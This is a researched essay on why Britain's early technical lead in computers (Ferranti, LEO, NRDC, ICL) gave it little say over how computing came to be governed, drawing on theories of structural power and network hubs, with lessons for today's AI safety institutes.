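# Why early technical leadership in computing did not give nations influence over its governance, and what that means for AI safety institutes

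## What is the difference between leading a technology and governing it?

The governance of computing consists of the standards, laws, export controls, tests and institutions that determine what people may build, sell, connect or release. Technical leadership means being first or best at building working systems, or at the research behind them. The early history of computers gives some reason to doubt that leadership brings governance with it, even though those who understand a machine best seem best placed to write its rules. Britain and France both did pioneering work, but neither gained much say over the rules under which the world came to use computers. In June 1948 Frederic Williams, Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill ran the first program on an electronic stored-program computer, in Manchester, and by 1951 Britain had both a commercial computer from the engineering firm Ferranti and LEO,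 which a catering company built for its own office work. France later paid for a national computer industry under the Plan Calcul, and its engineers built a pioneering computer network.

The difference between leading a technology and governing it matters again because several governments now run institutes that study the most advanced AI systems. These institutes can hope to earn research standing, meaning the respect that other experts and governments have for their technical work. Britain and France had plenty of it in computing, so the institutes can learn from the reasons it gave them so little influence over how computing was governed.

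### The machines and the institutes

A stored-program computer reads its instructions directly from fast electronic memory, so a new task needs only a new program. On earlier machines, operators changed the task by rewiring a plugboard, or waited while the machine read its instructions from punched tape. The Manchester machine had only 1,024 bits of memory, and its builders meant it to test a new kind of memory rather than to do practical calculations. But the design meant that customers could accumulate programs, a commercial consequence that nobody needed to worry about in 1948.

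Mainframes are the large central computers that companies, banks and ministries began to buy in the 1950s. One machine often handled the payroll, accounts and records of a whole organisation, and after a few years the organisation owned many programs. Software compatibility means that a program for one machine can run on another without being rewritten. A customer whose programs run only on one maker's machines will hesitate to buy from another, however good the alternative.

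Unlike those programs, modern AI models get most of their abilities from training on very large amounts of data, and few from rules that a programmer wrote. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that make them are frontier developers. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests and studies advanced AI, whether its name includes "safety", "security" or "standards". Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading systems before and after release and informs policymakers about the risks.

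### Four meanings of a lead

Saying that a country "leads in computing" can mean several things. A country has a research lead if its laboratories are the first to make something work, and an industrial lead if its firms make it in quantity, at a price and with the service that customers want. A country can also lead in using the technology across its economy, which scholars call diffusion. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers, described diffusion in a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) as the spread of a technology across a population of users. Ding examined the historical record and found diffusion more central to competition between great powers than it is in the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating one new industry, as Britain did with cotton textiles.

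Ding, however, writes about economic strength, and a country can grow rich from computers while taking every rule about them from abroad. Influence over the rules is a fourth thing, the ability to decide what other people may build, sell, connect or release.

A country can lead in computing research, industry or use without leading in the other two. It can do the best research and sell few machines, or buy all its machines from abroad and use them better than the countries that make them. An industrial lead tends to give a firm some say over the rules because customers get used to its product. Wide use also gives a country some influence because foreign suppliers don't want to lose it as a market. A research lead gives no direct say over the rules until somebody turns it into a product or a bargaining position.

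### How a rule comes to bind

Manufacturers follow technical rules they did not write for four common reasons, and these reasons require quite different assets from whoever wants to set the rules.

A technical standard may take hold simply because buyers adopt it. Suppose a firm called Halden sells a payroll machine that stores each employee's record in exactly 96 characters, and most large employers buy one. A rival brings out a faster machine with longer records. It sells badly because buyers would have to convert ten years of wage records, so the rival builds a machine that reads 96-character records instead. The format is now a de facto standard, controlled by the firm that has the customers, although no official required it.

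A standards body may have agreed the rule. For example, a committee of engineers from twelve countries might have to choose the shape of the plug that connects computers to printers. One delegate comes from a country that makes no computers, but she has tested every candidate plug, writes the draft and attends every meeting. The committee publishes her design as a formal standard. Knowledge counts for a good deal here, more than it did for Halden's rival. But a manufacturer can usually ignore a formal standard until customers ask for it or a law refers to it.

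A law lets a state make compliance a condition of entry to its market. For example, an imaginary federation of 200 million people might forbid its hospitals to buy diagnostic software that misses more than one tumour in a hundred. A foreign company with no staff in the federation might then rewrite its product to pass and sell that version everywhere, because maintaining two versions would cost more than it saved. The federation would need a market worth entering and officials competent to judge the test, but it would not need to invent anything.

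Controlling the supply of a technology gives a country influence over its buyers. Suppose one country has the only factory that can grind a lens every chip plant needs. Its government lets the factory export only to plants that promise not to serve certain armies, and plants in thirty countries sign. This is leverage in its simplest form, the ability to change what others do by granting or withholding something they need. The government's leverage depends on the factory's know-how, but lasts only while nobody else can grind the lens.

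Real rules usually mix these. A committee may adopt what customers already use as a formal standard, and a legislature may save itself work by writing a formal standard into law. But being first is not enough in any of the four cases. An inventor who gains customers or keeps a monopoly can use that position to set rules. An expert with neither can influence a rule's content, by drafting the standard or designing the hospital test, but must rely on other people's purchases or laws to give it force.

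### Structural power

Susan Strange, a scholar of international relations, developed a general account of this kind of advantage. She distinguished relational power, which is one party's ability to get its way with another directly, from structural power, which is "the power to decide how things shall be done" (*States and Markets*, 1988, quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). Whoever has structural power shapes the framework within which other states, their firms and even their scientists must work.

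Strange was arguing against a school of mostly American scholars who believed that the United States was losing its hold on the world economy. According to *Strangely inspired* (Haggart and Germain, 2025), she accepted that Washington seemed less able to achieve its aims directly, but held that American regulatory agencies, American ideas and the market-defining role of American firms were as powerful as ever. The role of firms matters for computing because, if a company's machines define a market, foreign engineers must design around them even if no government orders them to.

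In Strange's account, structural power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Knowledge gives power to people who possess it and can also restrict access to it or set the terms of access. To gain this power, a country in Britain's position in 1948 needed to control access to its knowledge as well as possess it. A laboratory gives up the power when it publishes its designs. Strange added that this sort of power can easily lie partly outside any state's control, as it does when a company holds the knowledge and decides who can use it.

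The theory therefore predicts that a country with knowledge but little market and no critical supply will work inside frameworks that others have built, unless it can withhold something they want. Haggart and Germain's revision of the theory is more hopeful. It splits power over knowledge into two kinds. Knowledge-regulation is control over how people create, spread and use knowledge. Knowledge-legitimation is the ability to determine who counts as an expert, and which policies and norms count as legitimate. A country could give up most of its knowledge-regulation by publishing everything it knew, while foreigners still deferred to its experts. This is probably the best argument for a public research institute that the theory can support. But Haggart and Germain think this kind of authority has been moving toward private technology companies, which gather the data and build the networks that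 process it. If so, a public institute that studies these companies must also compete with them to be recognized as an expert.

Strange's framework may be closer to a list of places to look than a source of predictions, because she insisted that who holds structural power must be investigated in each case. Carla Norrlöf, a critic whom Haggart and Germain discuss, objects that Strange never gave a convincing account of how the four structures interact. The framework has a more serious gap for a technically strong country of middling size. Strange, as Gwynn notes, disregarded international organisations and regimes completely, and treated the rules of trade as a reflection of what the most powerful states wanted. Yet the delegate with the well-tested plug had her chance in a committee, so a theory that leaves out committees will tend to make such a country look weaker than it is.

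### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives Strange's idea a more definite mechanism. It describes systems such as payment systems, supply chains and the internet as networks of nodes (such as banks or internet exchange points) and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Many services also become more valuable as more people use them, and the operators of central nodes learn more from their position than those of marginal ones. Over time, a few hubs carry most of the traffic. They are then hard to dislodge, because a user who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays, and a challenger must persuade many users to move together.

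Businesses build these hubs for profit or efficiency, not statecraft. But a state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or limit or penalise others' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general idea in terms of bargaining, where an actor exploits its network position to gain an advantage over others.

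The banking cooperative SWIFT shows how a system built for ordinary business can later give governments power. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to send payment instructions to one another, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from a single New York bank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and the United States and its European allies could cut off a country's banks when they agreed to do so.

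A state needs both a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies to act on it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could oblige internet companies to hand over information (the "panopticon" effect) but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the network (the "chokepoint" effect).

Farrell and Newman argue that a country with knowledge but no hub cannot coerce others in this way, although it may be able to disrupt. Technical distinction is not one of their conditions. They give the example of Jon Postel, one of the engineers who had led the internet's early technical development. In the 1990s he worked with the Internet Society and the UN's telecommunications agency to plan a global institution to regulate the internet. Few people had better technical credentials, but the American government had jurisdiction, and it stopped the plan and threatened him with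 criminal sanctions.

Before the First World War, Britain held this kind of power itself. It had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure for international trade, and it drew up extensive plans to use that monopoly against its enemies' economies. Britain's later lead in computing did not restore this power, which had come from controlling the infrastructure.

On this theory, a pioneer's head start matters only if it gathers users before somebody else does. Hubs grow because newcomers connect to nodes that already have ties, and inventing something first does not create ties. The Manchester machine of 1948, for example, had no customers.

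The theory also covers only coercion through networks. Farrell and Newman distinguish this from the power of a large market and from one country's simple dependence on another's goods. They also exclude commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. A state that fails their test might still have influence by closing its market or winning an argument in a standards committee.

### What the comparison can bear

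In the 1950s and 1960s, the British and French governments wanted a computing industry, machines for defence, and independence from American suppliers. It is fair to judge their policies by whether they got those things. They mostly did not set out to govern computing, and they seldom pursued influence over standards and export rules for its own sake. Their lack of influence was often a by-product of other choices rather than a failed aim.

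The history can therefore show only that technical leadership did not bring influence on its own, in decades when governments mostly used it for other purposes. A government that deliberately used its research standing to shape the rules might have succeeded.

Today's safety institutes also differ from Ferranti, which built and sold computers, in that they examine models other people build. They therefore start from a weaker industrial position than Britain had in 1951. Making rules is not necessarily their job either. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. If it ends up with little influence over the rules, that may be partly because ministers gave it a different task.

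## How far ahead was Britain, and why did Ferranti and LEO not keep the lead?

Britain did lead in building computers, but only by months. *The rhetoric of Americanisation* (Reid, 2007) counts only four stored-program machines of the kind Alan Turing had envisaged at work anywhere by 1950. Two were British, and a former British radar researcher had built a third in Australia. American engineers had circulated the best-known design for such a machine in 1945, but their team then broke up, largely over who owned the patents, and this delayed several American machines. The United States was also in less of a hurry. It already had a large stock of electronic and electromechanical calculators, which *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980) suggests met many of its immediate needs.

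### The Manchester and Cambridge machines

The Manchester team owed its success to a new kind of memory. A cathode-ray tube, the glass screen of a radar set or an old television, can hold a pattern of charged spots, but the charge soon leaks away. Frederic Williams found that a plate over the front of the tube picked up a pulse showing what each spot had held. A circuit could therefore keep reading the spots and rewriting them before they faded. By the autumn of 1947 his team could store 2,048 digits this way. A computer with a Williams tube could read any item in its memory directly. In the main rival, the mercury delay line, data travelled as pulses of sound through a tank of mercury, and the computer had to wait for the right pulse to come round.

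At Cambridge, Maurice Wilkes chose delay lines, which he knew from wartime work on radar. His machine, EDSAC, ran in May 1949. The Manchester machine of 1948 had been only a test bed, and the Centre for Computing History lists EDSAC as the first fully functional stored-program computer.

The government moved quickly to get the Manchester design into production. In October 1948 Sir Ben Lockspeiser, chief scientist at the Ministry of Supply, wrote to Ferranti, the local electrical firm, telling it to do what the university wanted and promising to pay. Peter Hall, who later ran Ferranti's computer department, recalled in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005) that the funding came to £35,000 a year for five years. Ferranti had no specification to meet and was not required to deliver anything.

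Ferranti delivered the first Mark I to Manchester University on 12 February 1951. The US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, the leading American commercial computer, in March, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Ferranti Mark 1 delivered to Manchester University*. Britain was therefore a month ahead in commercial machines.

Ferranti built nine of these computers, seven of them a revised model called the Mark I Star, and delivered the last in October 1957. Our Computer Heritage's *Deliveries of Ferranti Mark I and Mark I Star Computers* (2024) lists the buyers as the universities of Manchester and Toronto, a computing institute in Rome, Shell's laboratory in Amsterdam, three British defence and intelligence establishments and two aviation firms. Almost all of them used the machines for difficult calculations in engineering, science or mathematics, which few organisations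 needed to do.

### How a caterer built an office computer

J. Lyons, which ran bakeries and tea shops, wanted a computer for a different reason: to make its clerical work more efficient. It had employed John Simmons, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, for this purpose since the 1920s. His department had become known for its use of punched-card machines, which sorted and added up records stored as holes in cards.

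Lavington prints extracts from a diary by Raymond Thompson, who led the Lyons computer project. In May 1947 Thompson and a colleague visited Princeton to ask about electronic calculators. Herman Goldstine, their American contact, told Cambridge about them, and a professor there invited them to see EDSAC. That November the Lyons board gave Cambridge £2,500 and lent it a member of staff for six months. In January 1949, before EDSAC had run, Lyons hired an electronic engineer, John Pinkerton. He studied clerical procedures before spending a few weeks at Cambridge learning about the computer.

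Lyons contracted out the circuit panels that July. In August its planners began to analyse clerical work systematically, because they had to decide how to organise a job for the machine before anyone could program it. The company named the machine LEO, for Lyons Electronic Office.

Building the calculator turned out to be easier than getting data in and out of it. A scientist might feed in a few numbers and wait an hour for the result, but a payroll needs a little arithmetic on thousands of records, so data has to go in and out about as fast as the machine can calculate. Lyons told its suppliers this in 1949 and ordered a magnetic-tape system from Standard Telephones. The equipment arrived late and never became reliable. Lyons gave up on it in August 1953 and used card readers and punches from the British Tabulating Machine Company instead.

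Meanwhile, in April 1951, Lyons's directors watched LEO perform clerical tasks, and on 5 September it ran a job for the company's bakeries and got the right answers. Faults in the part that generated printed characters at first prevented Lyons from running the job regularly, but the job became routine before the end of the year. In a 59-hour test in January 1952, LEO did useful work for just over 51 hours. A full payroll trial followed a year later, and in December 1953 Lyons held a party to mark the machine's completion.

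Lyons took almost seven years to get from its first enquiry to a finished machine. In November 1954 it founded Leo Computers to sell a successor, LEO II, which first reached a customer in 1957. Lyons understood office computing earlier than almost anyone, but it didn't make its first sale until six years after the bakery job.

### The corporation that held the patents

The National Research Development Corporation (NRDC) was the British state's main means of turning this research into an industry. Parliament created it in 1948 to hold patents on inventions from publicly funded research and to get industry to develop them. Its managing director, Lord Halsbury, could borrow up to £5 million from the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce. But NRDC had to repay the money with interest, and its official John Crawley recalled in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (1993) that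 it had five years to do so. These terms gave NRDC good reason to prefer inventions that would earn royalties quickly over slower, riskier projects. By January 1954, it had spent far less than £5 million, according to a speaker in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1954).

NRDC's first deal was with IBM, the American punched-card company, which wanted the Williams tube for its first large computers, beginning with one for defence customers. Halsbury and Williams travelled to the United States late in 1949 and agreed an option, which became a full licence early in 1950. By Reid's account, IBM had no suitable memory of its own and had decided against mercury delay lines, so for a while a British public body controlled a technology that IBM badly wanted.

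NRDC used this leverage to earn money. Li's *The National Research and Development Corporation (NRDC)* puts its total patent income up to 1961 at about £370,000, of which it kept nearly £100,000 after expenses and the shares it owed to others. The £370,000 came from all licensees, so IBM had paid at most that much by then. NRDC spent more than this total on a single model of computer.

An internal memorandum from around June 1949 proposed a bolder plan, in which NRDC would keep the manufacture of the tubes in Britain and export them through a small American company, from which any American computer maker would have had to buy them. Reid regards the decision to license IBM instead as a missed opportunity, since the export plan would have left control in Britain and brought in money for longer. He may be right about the money, but magnetic-core memory began to replace the tubes within a few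 years, and a supplier that pressed its customers too hard would have given them a reason to switch sooner. Britain might have used the tube to get a better price, or perhaps some orders for British machines, but it could hardly have gained a lasting say in how Americans built computers.

From 1951 NRDC also paid for computers directly. It ordered four Mark I Stars from Ferranti, later raising the order to six, and Ferranti resold them as NRDC's agent for costs plus 7.5 per cent. All six sold, and the project roughly broke even. A second contract, for a smaller machine called Pegasus, went badly. NRDC had expected to spend about £220,000 but paid £513,600, because Sir Vincent de Ferranti, who owned the firm, had refused to sign until NRDC removed the ceiling on costs. By the time anyone noticed the overrun, Ferranti had taken orders for most of the machines at prices based on the old estimates.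 After NRDC threatened legal action, Sir Vincent settled by returning £75,000.

These sums were small. By Li's figures, NRDC spent a total of £977,000 on the Mark I Star, Pegasus and a prototype from another firm, Elliott Brothers, and recovered £906,000. Three of the best-known British computer projects of the decade therefore cost it about £72,000 before overheads.

### How many computers

The table compares Lavington's figures for British sales with sales of the two IBM machines that most offices of the period would have known. IBM's 650 was a medium-sized computer that worked with a customer's existing punched cards, and the 1401 was its cheaper, transistorised successor.

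| Computer | First delivered | Approximate number sold or built |
|---|---|---|
| Ferranti Mark I and Mark I Star | 1951 | 9 |
| Ferranti Pegasus | 1956 | 38 |
| Ferranti Mercury | 1957 | 19 |
| LEO II | 1957 | 13 |
| LEO III | 1962 | 100 |
| IBM 650 | 1954 | nearly 2,000 |
| IBM 1401 | 1960 | more than 10,000 |

Ferranti sold 68 of the valve computers it introduced in the 1950s, 15 of them abroad. IBM made nearly thirty 650s for each of those 68, and most LEO IIIs came after Britain had lost its lead, which happened quickly. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories reported in *Analysis and Trends* (1961) that American spending on computing equipment rose from $10 million a year in 1953 to $100 million in 1956. During those years Ferranti was still working through its orders for the Mark I Star.

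Britain also had far fewer computers in use than the United States. An American census, quoted in *1961, Number of Computers Per Million Persons*, found 4,718 machines installed in the United States at the end of 1960 and 7,445 a year later. For Britain, a government estimate in Hansard (1967) gives 10 computers per million people in 1962. For a population of about 53 million, that implies some 530 machines, or one for every fourteen in the United States. The ratio is rough because the estimate came with a warning that countries may have defined "computer" differently.

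The comparison is still useful because the gap can be split into two factors. The United States had about three and a half times Britain's population and about four times as many computers per person. The same table shows that the fourfold gap remained in 1965, with 26 computers per million people in Britain and 104 in the United States. Britain's smaller home market, in the sense of fewer people, therefore accounts for only half of the difference. The other half is that British organisations used fewer computers relative to the country's population.

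Britain's case fits Jeffrey Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading its use well. Blachman (1961), in *The State of Digital Technology in Europe*, ranked Britain clearly second to the United States, ahead of West Germany, the Soviet Union and France. Blachman had just spent two years in London for the US Navy's research office and knew the laboratories. Yet according to figures in Hansard, West Germany had 12 computers per million people in 1962 and France had 11, both slightly more than Britain. The margin is too small to support a strong conclusion, but given Britain's record of invention, one might have expected it to be well ahead of both.

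Spreading a technology also takes trained people, and Ding puts more weight on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones. In 1960 the American government employed about 4,000 specialists, around half of them programmers, to run 237 computers. British government departments installed only 56 computers in the five years to March 1964, according to Hansard (1964). A de facto standard begins as staff at each new installation learn to depend on a particular maker's machines, and British makers had few installations.

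British designs did influence later computers. Lavington names Pegasus as the model for the internal registers of several machines, including IBM's System/360. But Ferranti gained no influence over other companies' customers when those companies used its ideas.

### Why the lead went

Hall, who had to compete with IBM, blames American military money and a protected American market. He says IBM received about $500 million in the 1950s to develop computers for SAGE, the American air-defence network, and that this was nearly 60 per cent of its development budget. At the exchange rate of the time, that is almost £180 million, or more than 180 times what NRDC spent on the three projects above. Hall was an interested party and was speaking from memory, but the conclusion would hold even if his figure were several times too high. The British state also bought computers for defence, but it could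 not pay for a company's engineering on that scale.

Hall also tried to sell Atlas in the United States. Atlas was a very large computer that Ferranti developed with Manchester University. Engineers at Boeing and staff at the Prudential insurance company were keen, but senior managers at both refused. Hall attributes this to the Buy American Act, which formally applied only to defence contracts, but companies that did business with the government felt safer following it for all their purchases. Atlas also could not yet be fully demonstrated, which can't have helped, though Hall says that Americans did not require full demonstrations from their own suppliers.

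An earlier and better chance to sell to the Americans came late in 1950, when Halsbury came to believe that the US government wanted ten computers for delivery in 1952 and that no American firm could make them in time. He cabled London repeatedly to ask for a British supplier. Elliott Brothers offered ten machines of its own design, but nobody could promise the kind the Americans apparently wanted, and Crawley records that no sale followed. If Halsbury was right about the order, Britain had a research lead and a waiting customer but no factory ready. American defence spending cannot explain that failure, since most of the SAGE money came later.

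It also does not explain why IBM did so well in ordinary offices. IBM already rented punched-card machines to these offices, so it knew their work and had salesmen who visited regularly. In Britain, Ferranti and Elliott could build computers, but British Tabulating Machine and its rival Powers-Samas had the office customers.

At NRDC's first board meeting, in July 1949, Halsbury proposed bringing together an electronics company and a punched-card company to make a computer for business. He then spent up to two years on working parties and meetings, which he later described as "trying to push mules uphill". The companies distrusted the government and doubted that computers had a commercial future. Some told NRDC that they could manage without its help if a need for computers did arise. This was understandable from their point of view, since British Tabulating Machine's sales of card equipment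 did not begin to fall until 1962.

This split between the computer builders and the office-machine firms seems the strongest explanation, because it accounts for the low use of computers in Britain as well as the low sales. Reid similarly argues that the separation of state-backed research from the office-machine companies mattered more than the size of the British industry. The split also shows that research standing counted for little on its own. NRDC held the patents and had eminent scientists on its board, but it had nothing that the punched-card companies thought they needed.

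The number of British firms made matters worse. According to Lavington, in January 1963 Ferranti and ICT (formed by the 1959 merger of British Tabulating Machine and Powers-Samas) each accounted for a quarter of the value of computers installed in Britain. English Electric had 13 per cent, Elliott 12 and Leo 7. British companies still held about four fifths of the installed market at home, although that figure includes machines bought years earlier and is weak evidence about new orders. They were dividing a small market, and each had to pay for its own designs. Some had already begun to build American designs, such as English Electric's KDP10 of 1961, a version of an RCA computer.

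Public money reinforced these divisions. When Ferranti asked NRDC to support Atlas, another British company, EMI, had also proposed a very large machine. NRDC felt it had to be fair to both, so it gave Ferranti £300,000 and EMI £250,000, each far less than was needed.

The charge of weak marketing is harder to judge. Ferranti concentrated on scientific users, and it sold only two of its Perseus, a large machine for commercial data processing. But it hired Bernard Swann, a senior government statistician, in the early 1950s to build up sales, and in 1956 it put a Pegasus in a London centre where customers could take courses, get help with their programs and buy time on the machine. Our Computer Heritage places Ferranti at the forefront of British companies in helping users at that time. The company took marketing seriously enough, but it started by selling to engineers, whereas IBM started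 by selling to offices.

Historians have also blamed the Ferranti family for preferring defence work, which was safer and more profitable than selling to offices. That preference may explain what Ferranti kept in the end, but it does not explain why the rest lost money. Sir Vincent told his managers that research should be good fun but that he would not fund the first computer himself. He later paid for the whole development of Mercury and most of that of Atlas, however, and Hall had great difficulty persuading the family to sell the computer business.

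The remaining explanation is government policy. Hendry's *Innovating for Failure* (1990) analyses how the industry failed despite NRDC's efforts to rationalise it. The record supports much of this criticism. NRDC saw what was wrong in 1949, but it had too little money to tempt the companies and no power to compel them, and its duty to treat them fairly led it to fund rivals. Reid objects that a history centred on NRDC leaves out the rest of government. This gap is important because the ministries were potentially the largest customers in the country, and they could have done more for the industry by ordering more computers for their own offices than NRDC could with its loans.

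### The sales of 1963

By the early 1960s Ferranti was working on two large computers, Atlas and Orion. Its estimate of the cost of making the first production Atlas rose from £375,000 in February 1959 to £930,000 in October 1962, and Orion ran into technical trouble. Ferranti had begun delivering both by 1963, but orders came slowly. Hall concluded that Ferranti had no future in mainstream computing on its own, and in September 1963 the company sold its main computer business to ICT. It kept the smaller computers it made for industrial process control and the armed forces.

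Leo Computers merged with English Electric's data-processing division in the same year to form English Electric Leo Computers. In 1964 English Electric bought out the share held by Lyons, a catering company, which then left the computer industry.

ICT also gained a design that Ferranti engineers had first sketched in 1961 and that Ferranti's Canadian subsidiary had turned into a working computer. ICT developed it into the 1900 series and sold it to the kind of business customer that Ferranti had never reached in large numbers. By 1968 customers had installed more than 1,000 of these machines, about fifteen times the number of valve computers Ferranti had ever sold. The comparison overstates ICT's success, because demand for computers had grown a great deal by then.

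## Did merging British firms into ICL give Britain more say?

By 1964 the two main British makers of office computers were ICT and English Electric, both much smaller than IBM. That October, Harold Wilson's Labour government took office and set up a Ministry of Technology responsible for computers. Peter Hall, by then at ICT, recalled in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* that Wilson liked to say he had given Frank Cousins, the first Minister of Technology, a month to save the British computer industry. Cousins proposed that the two firms merge, but both refused.

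The ministry turned to helping people use computers, through a National Computing Centre and new machines for universities. But Tony Benn, who succeeded Cousins in 1966, went back to the merger, which produced International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968. ICL became Britain's computing "national champion", which is a firm that a government merges, funds or favours so that the country keeps an industry.

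### What the ministry wanted

Benn gave MPs his reasons in a speech (Hansard, 1968). He said the computer market had grown by more than 25 per cent a year for a decade, and Britain's balance of payments would suffer badly unless British factories supplied much of the increase. American companies could spread their research costs over a huge home market, which included defence and space orders, and British firms could not. He also thought computers had become so basic to industry that Britain could not "afford to depend wholly on foreign or foreign-controlled manufacturers".

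Benn wanted the merger to provide a secure supply of computers, and the rules of computing had little to do with it. A domestic firm can provide a secure supply even if it follows foreign standards in every detail. He also wanted some influence over ICL's research, because the government was a major user of computers, and the terms gave the state a say in what this one company developed. He could nominate a director and would receive regular reports on the research programme, and ICL would get its full grants only if it raised its research spending by an agreed minimum.

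Benn also had a political motive. Reid found from the ministry's files that Benn wanted a merger he could show Parliament while it considered his Industrial Expansion Bill, which would let ministries invest directly in companies. The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, a state body that promoted mergers, was more cautious. It thought ICT was badly managed and wanted English Electric to absorb it slowly.

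### Two incompatible firms

ICT and English Electric had opposite ideas about how to compete with IBM. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could run the same programs. English Electric made its new System 4 range compatible with System/360. ICT kept its 1900 series incompatible because it feared that customers would treat a compatible machine as a copy and compare only the price.

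The 1900 stored each character in six bits, which allow 64 symbols, while System 4 followed IBM in using eight, which allow 256. The two ranges also had different instruction sets, so neither could run the other's programs.

Each company therefore wanted a merger in which its own range survived. English Electric offered to take over ICT's computer business but gave no guarantee to customers who owned a 1900, and ICT responded by proposing to take over English Electric's. In September 1966 the ministry's accountants advised that a single British manufacturer could not be achieved for the time being.

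Benn got round this by offering public money for the next range of computers only to a merged company. Engineers from both firms then concluded that they could design a range that would accept work from either old one. The final pressure to merge came in January 1968, when Plessey, a telecommunications manufacturer, announced that it meant to bid for ICT. English Electric needed £10 million to cover its losses on System 4 and feared that it would lose the government's money if Plessey took over ICT.

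The government agreed to put £17 million into ICL, with £13.5 million in research grants and £3.5 million for 10.5 per cent of the shares. English Electric and Plessey took 18 per cent each, and ICT's former shareholders kept a majority. Benn called ICL by far the largest specialist computer company outside the United States, but said in the same statement that it was 5 per cent of IBM's size (Hansard, 1968).

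The government's White Paper on the merger also recorded ICL's agreement not to sell, as prime contractor, data-processing equipment meant solely for defence systems or industrial control. English Electric had just acquired Elliott Automation, which worked in those fields. Reid argues that this division took British industry away from the American model that had inspired the merger. The agreement kept ICL out of the kind of military contracts that had paid for much of IBM's engineering.

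### The cost of the 2900

Benn had promised customers of both old ranges that they could move their work to the new one without difficulty. ICL therefore had to keep making and servicing two incompatible ranges while it designed a third to replace them. Virgilio Pasquali, who led the team that chose the design in 1969, recalled in *Resurrection* that ICL had to match IBM's machines at every size, although its total revenue was smaller than IBM's research budget.

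British research still influenced ICL's new design, which owed much to MU5, Manchester University's latest computer, but IBM's customers mattered more outside the company. In 1970 and 1971 ICL tried to share the work with CII, the firm at the centre of France's Plan Calcul. CII needed its future machines to handle IBM's data, so ICL changed the data formats of its new range to keep the talks going. Two national champions, each meant to reduce dependence on American suppliers, were designing around an American company's de facto standard. CII withdrew after the French government gave it more money.

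ICL launched the 2900 series in 1974. Abram, in *ICL a British flagship*, says the launch was two years late but calls the series' operating system a world leader. ICL also had to write expensive software that let a 2900 run work from the older machines. John Garrett, the Labour spokesman, said in a 1981 debate that the company had by then spent about £500 million on the range (Hansard, 1981).

The state paid a small part of the 2900's cost. In December 1971 ICL asked the government to underwrite £35 million. A new chairman raised the request to £107 million, and a new managing director cut it to £50 million. The government eventually agreed to about £40 million, which ICL would repay from any profits above 7.5 per cent of turnover. Hall says the company easily kept its profits below that level and repaid nothing. Together with the £17 million of 1968, the state's support came to about £57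 million, roughly a ninth of what ICL spent on the 2900.

### Buying from ICL

Preferential public purchasing probably helped ICL more than the grants did. Under the rules in Hansard (1971), government departments bought any computer more powerful than Ferranti's Atlas from ICL without inviting rival bids, as long as price, performance and delivery were satisfactory. They normally held a competition for smaller machines. Ministers also asked the nationalised industries to follow a similar policy from 1971 (Hansard, 1974).

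Hall used to complain that ICL would have won the orders anyway when it was competitive on price, performance and delivery, and that it needed help when it was not. He says that in practice civil servants did their best to prove to themselves that ICL's bids were competitive, and he thought the purchasing policy was vital to the company's survival. Reay Atkinson, who had headed the government's central computing agency, noted that departments paid for the policy from their own budgets, which made it acceptable to the Treasury.

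Peter Gershon, who began his career at ICL, told Abram's archive that most of the departments had technical problems with their ICL machines and often resented having no choice of supplier. GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, avoided buying from ICL by pointing out that it had to work with its American partner, and it bought from IBM instead.

Being such a large customer gave the government only limited leverage over ICL, because its departments depended on the company as much as ICL depended on them. Their programs ran only on ICL's machines, so ministers could not let the company fail, even though they could threaten to buy elsewhere next time.

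Britain's trade commitments ended its formal preference for ICL. In Hansard (1979), Paul Channon, the minister responsible, said that European Community rules and a new code on government procurement under GATT, the world trade agreement, now bound British purchasing. Britain had accepted these rules for the sake of trade in general. A Labour MP asked Channon to promise that Britain would keep its right to favour ICL, but he was not sure that he could. The preference ended on 31 December 1980, according to Hansard (1980). Even after that, the prime minister's own advisers argued for one more purchase from ICL without competition, according to a minute listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Procurement of Main Frame Computers*.

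The policy did more to protect ICL than to keep foreign suppliers out of the British market. ICL still had 35 per cent of that market in 1981, by Garrett's figures, but the foreign share of British purchases of computers and related equipment had risen from 20 to 60 per cent in ten years. ICL's worldwide share was much smaller, at 2.6 per cent of installed mainframes in 1971 against IBM's 62.1 per cent, according to the Law Gazette. With so small a share, ICL had little chance of making others follow a standard that only its own customers used.

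### The rescue of 1981 and Fujitsu

ICL grew quickly in the later 1970s, and the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, came to own a quarter of it. In January 1979 IBM announced a new range of computers at a third or a quarter of its previous prices. Margaret Thatcher's government took office that May and soon sold the state's stake at a profit of £24 million. A recession and a strong pound then added to the pressure from IBM's cheaper machines, and by early 1981 ICL was losing money.

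Thatcher's ministers disliked rescuing companies, but they guaranteed up to £200 million of bank lending to ICL for two years. Sir Keith Joseph, the industry secretary, explained in Hansard's *International Computers Ltd* that about 20 departments ran vital work, including defence and tax collection, on more than £300 million of ICL equipment, and that any doubt about its upkeep would have been very expensive. The purchasing policy had made ICL too important to abandon. Hayhoe, writing to Joseph in *Future of ICL*, welcomed the "breathing space" but warned of further problems from the government's dependence on the company.

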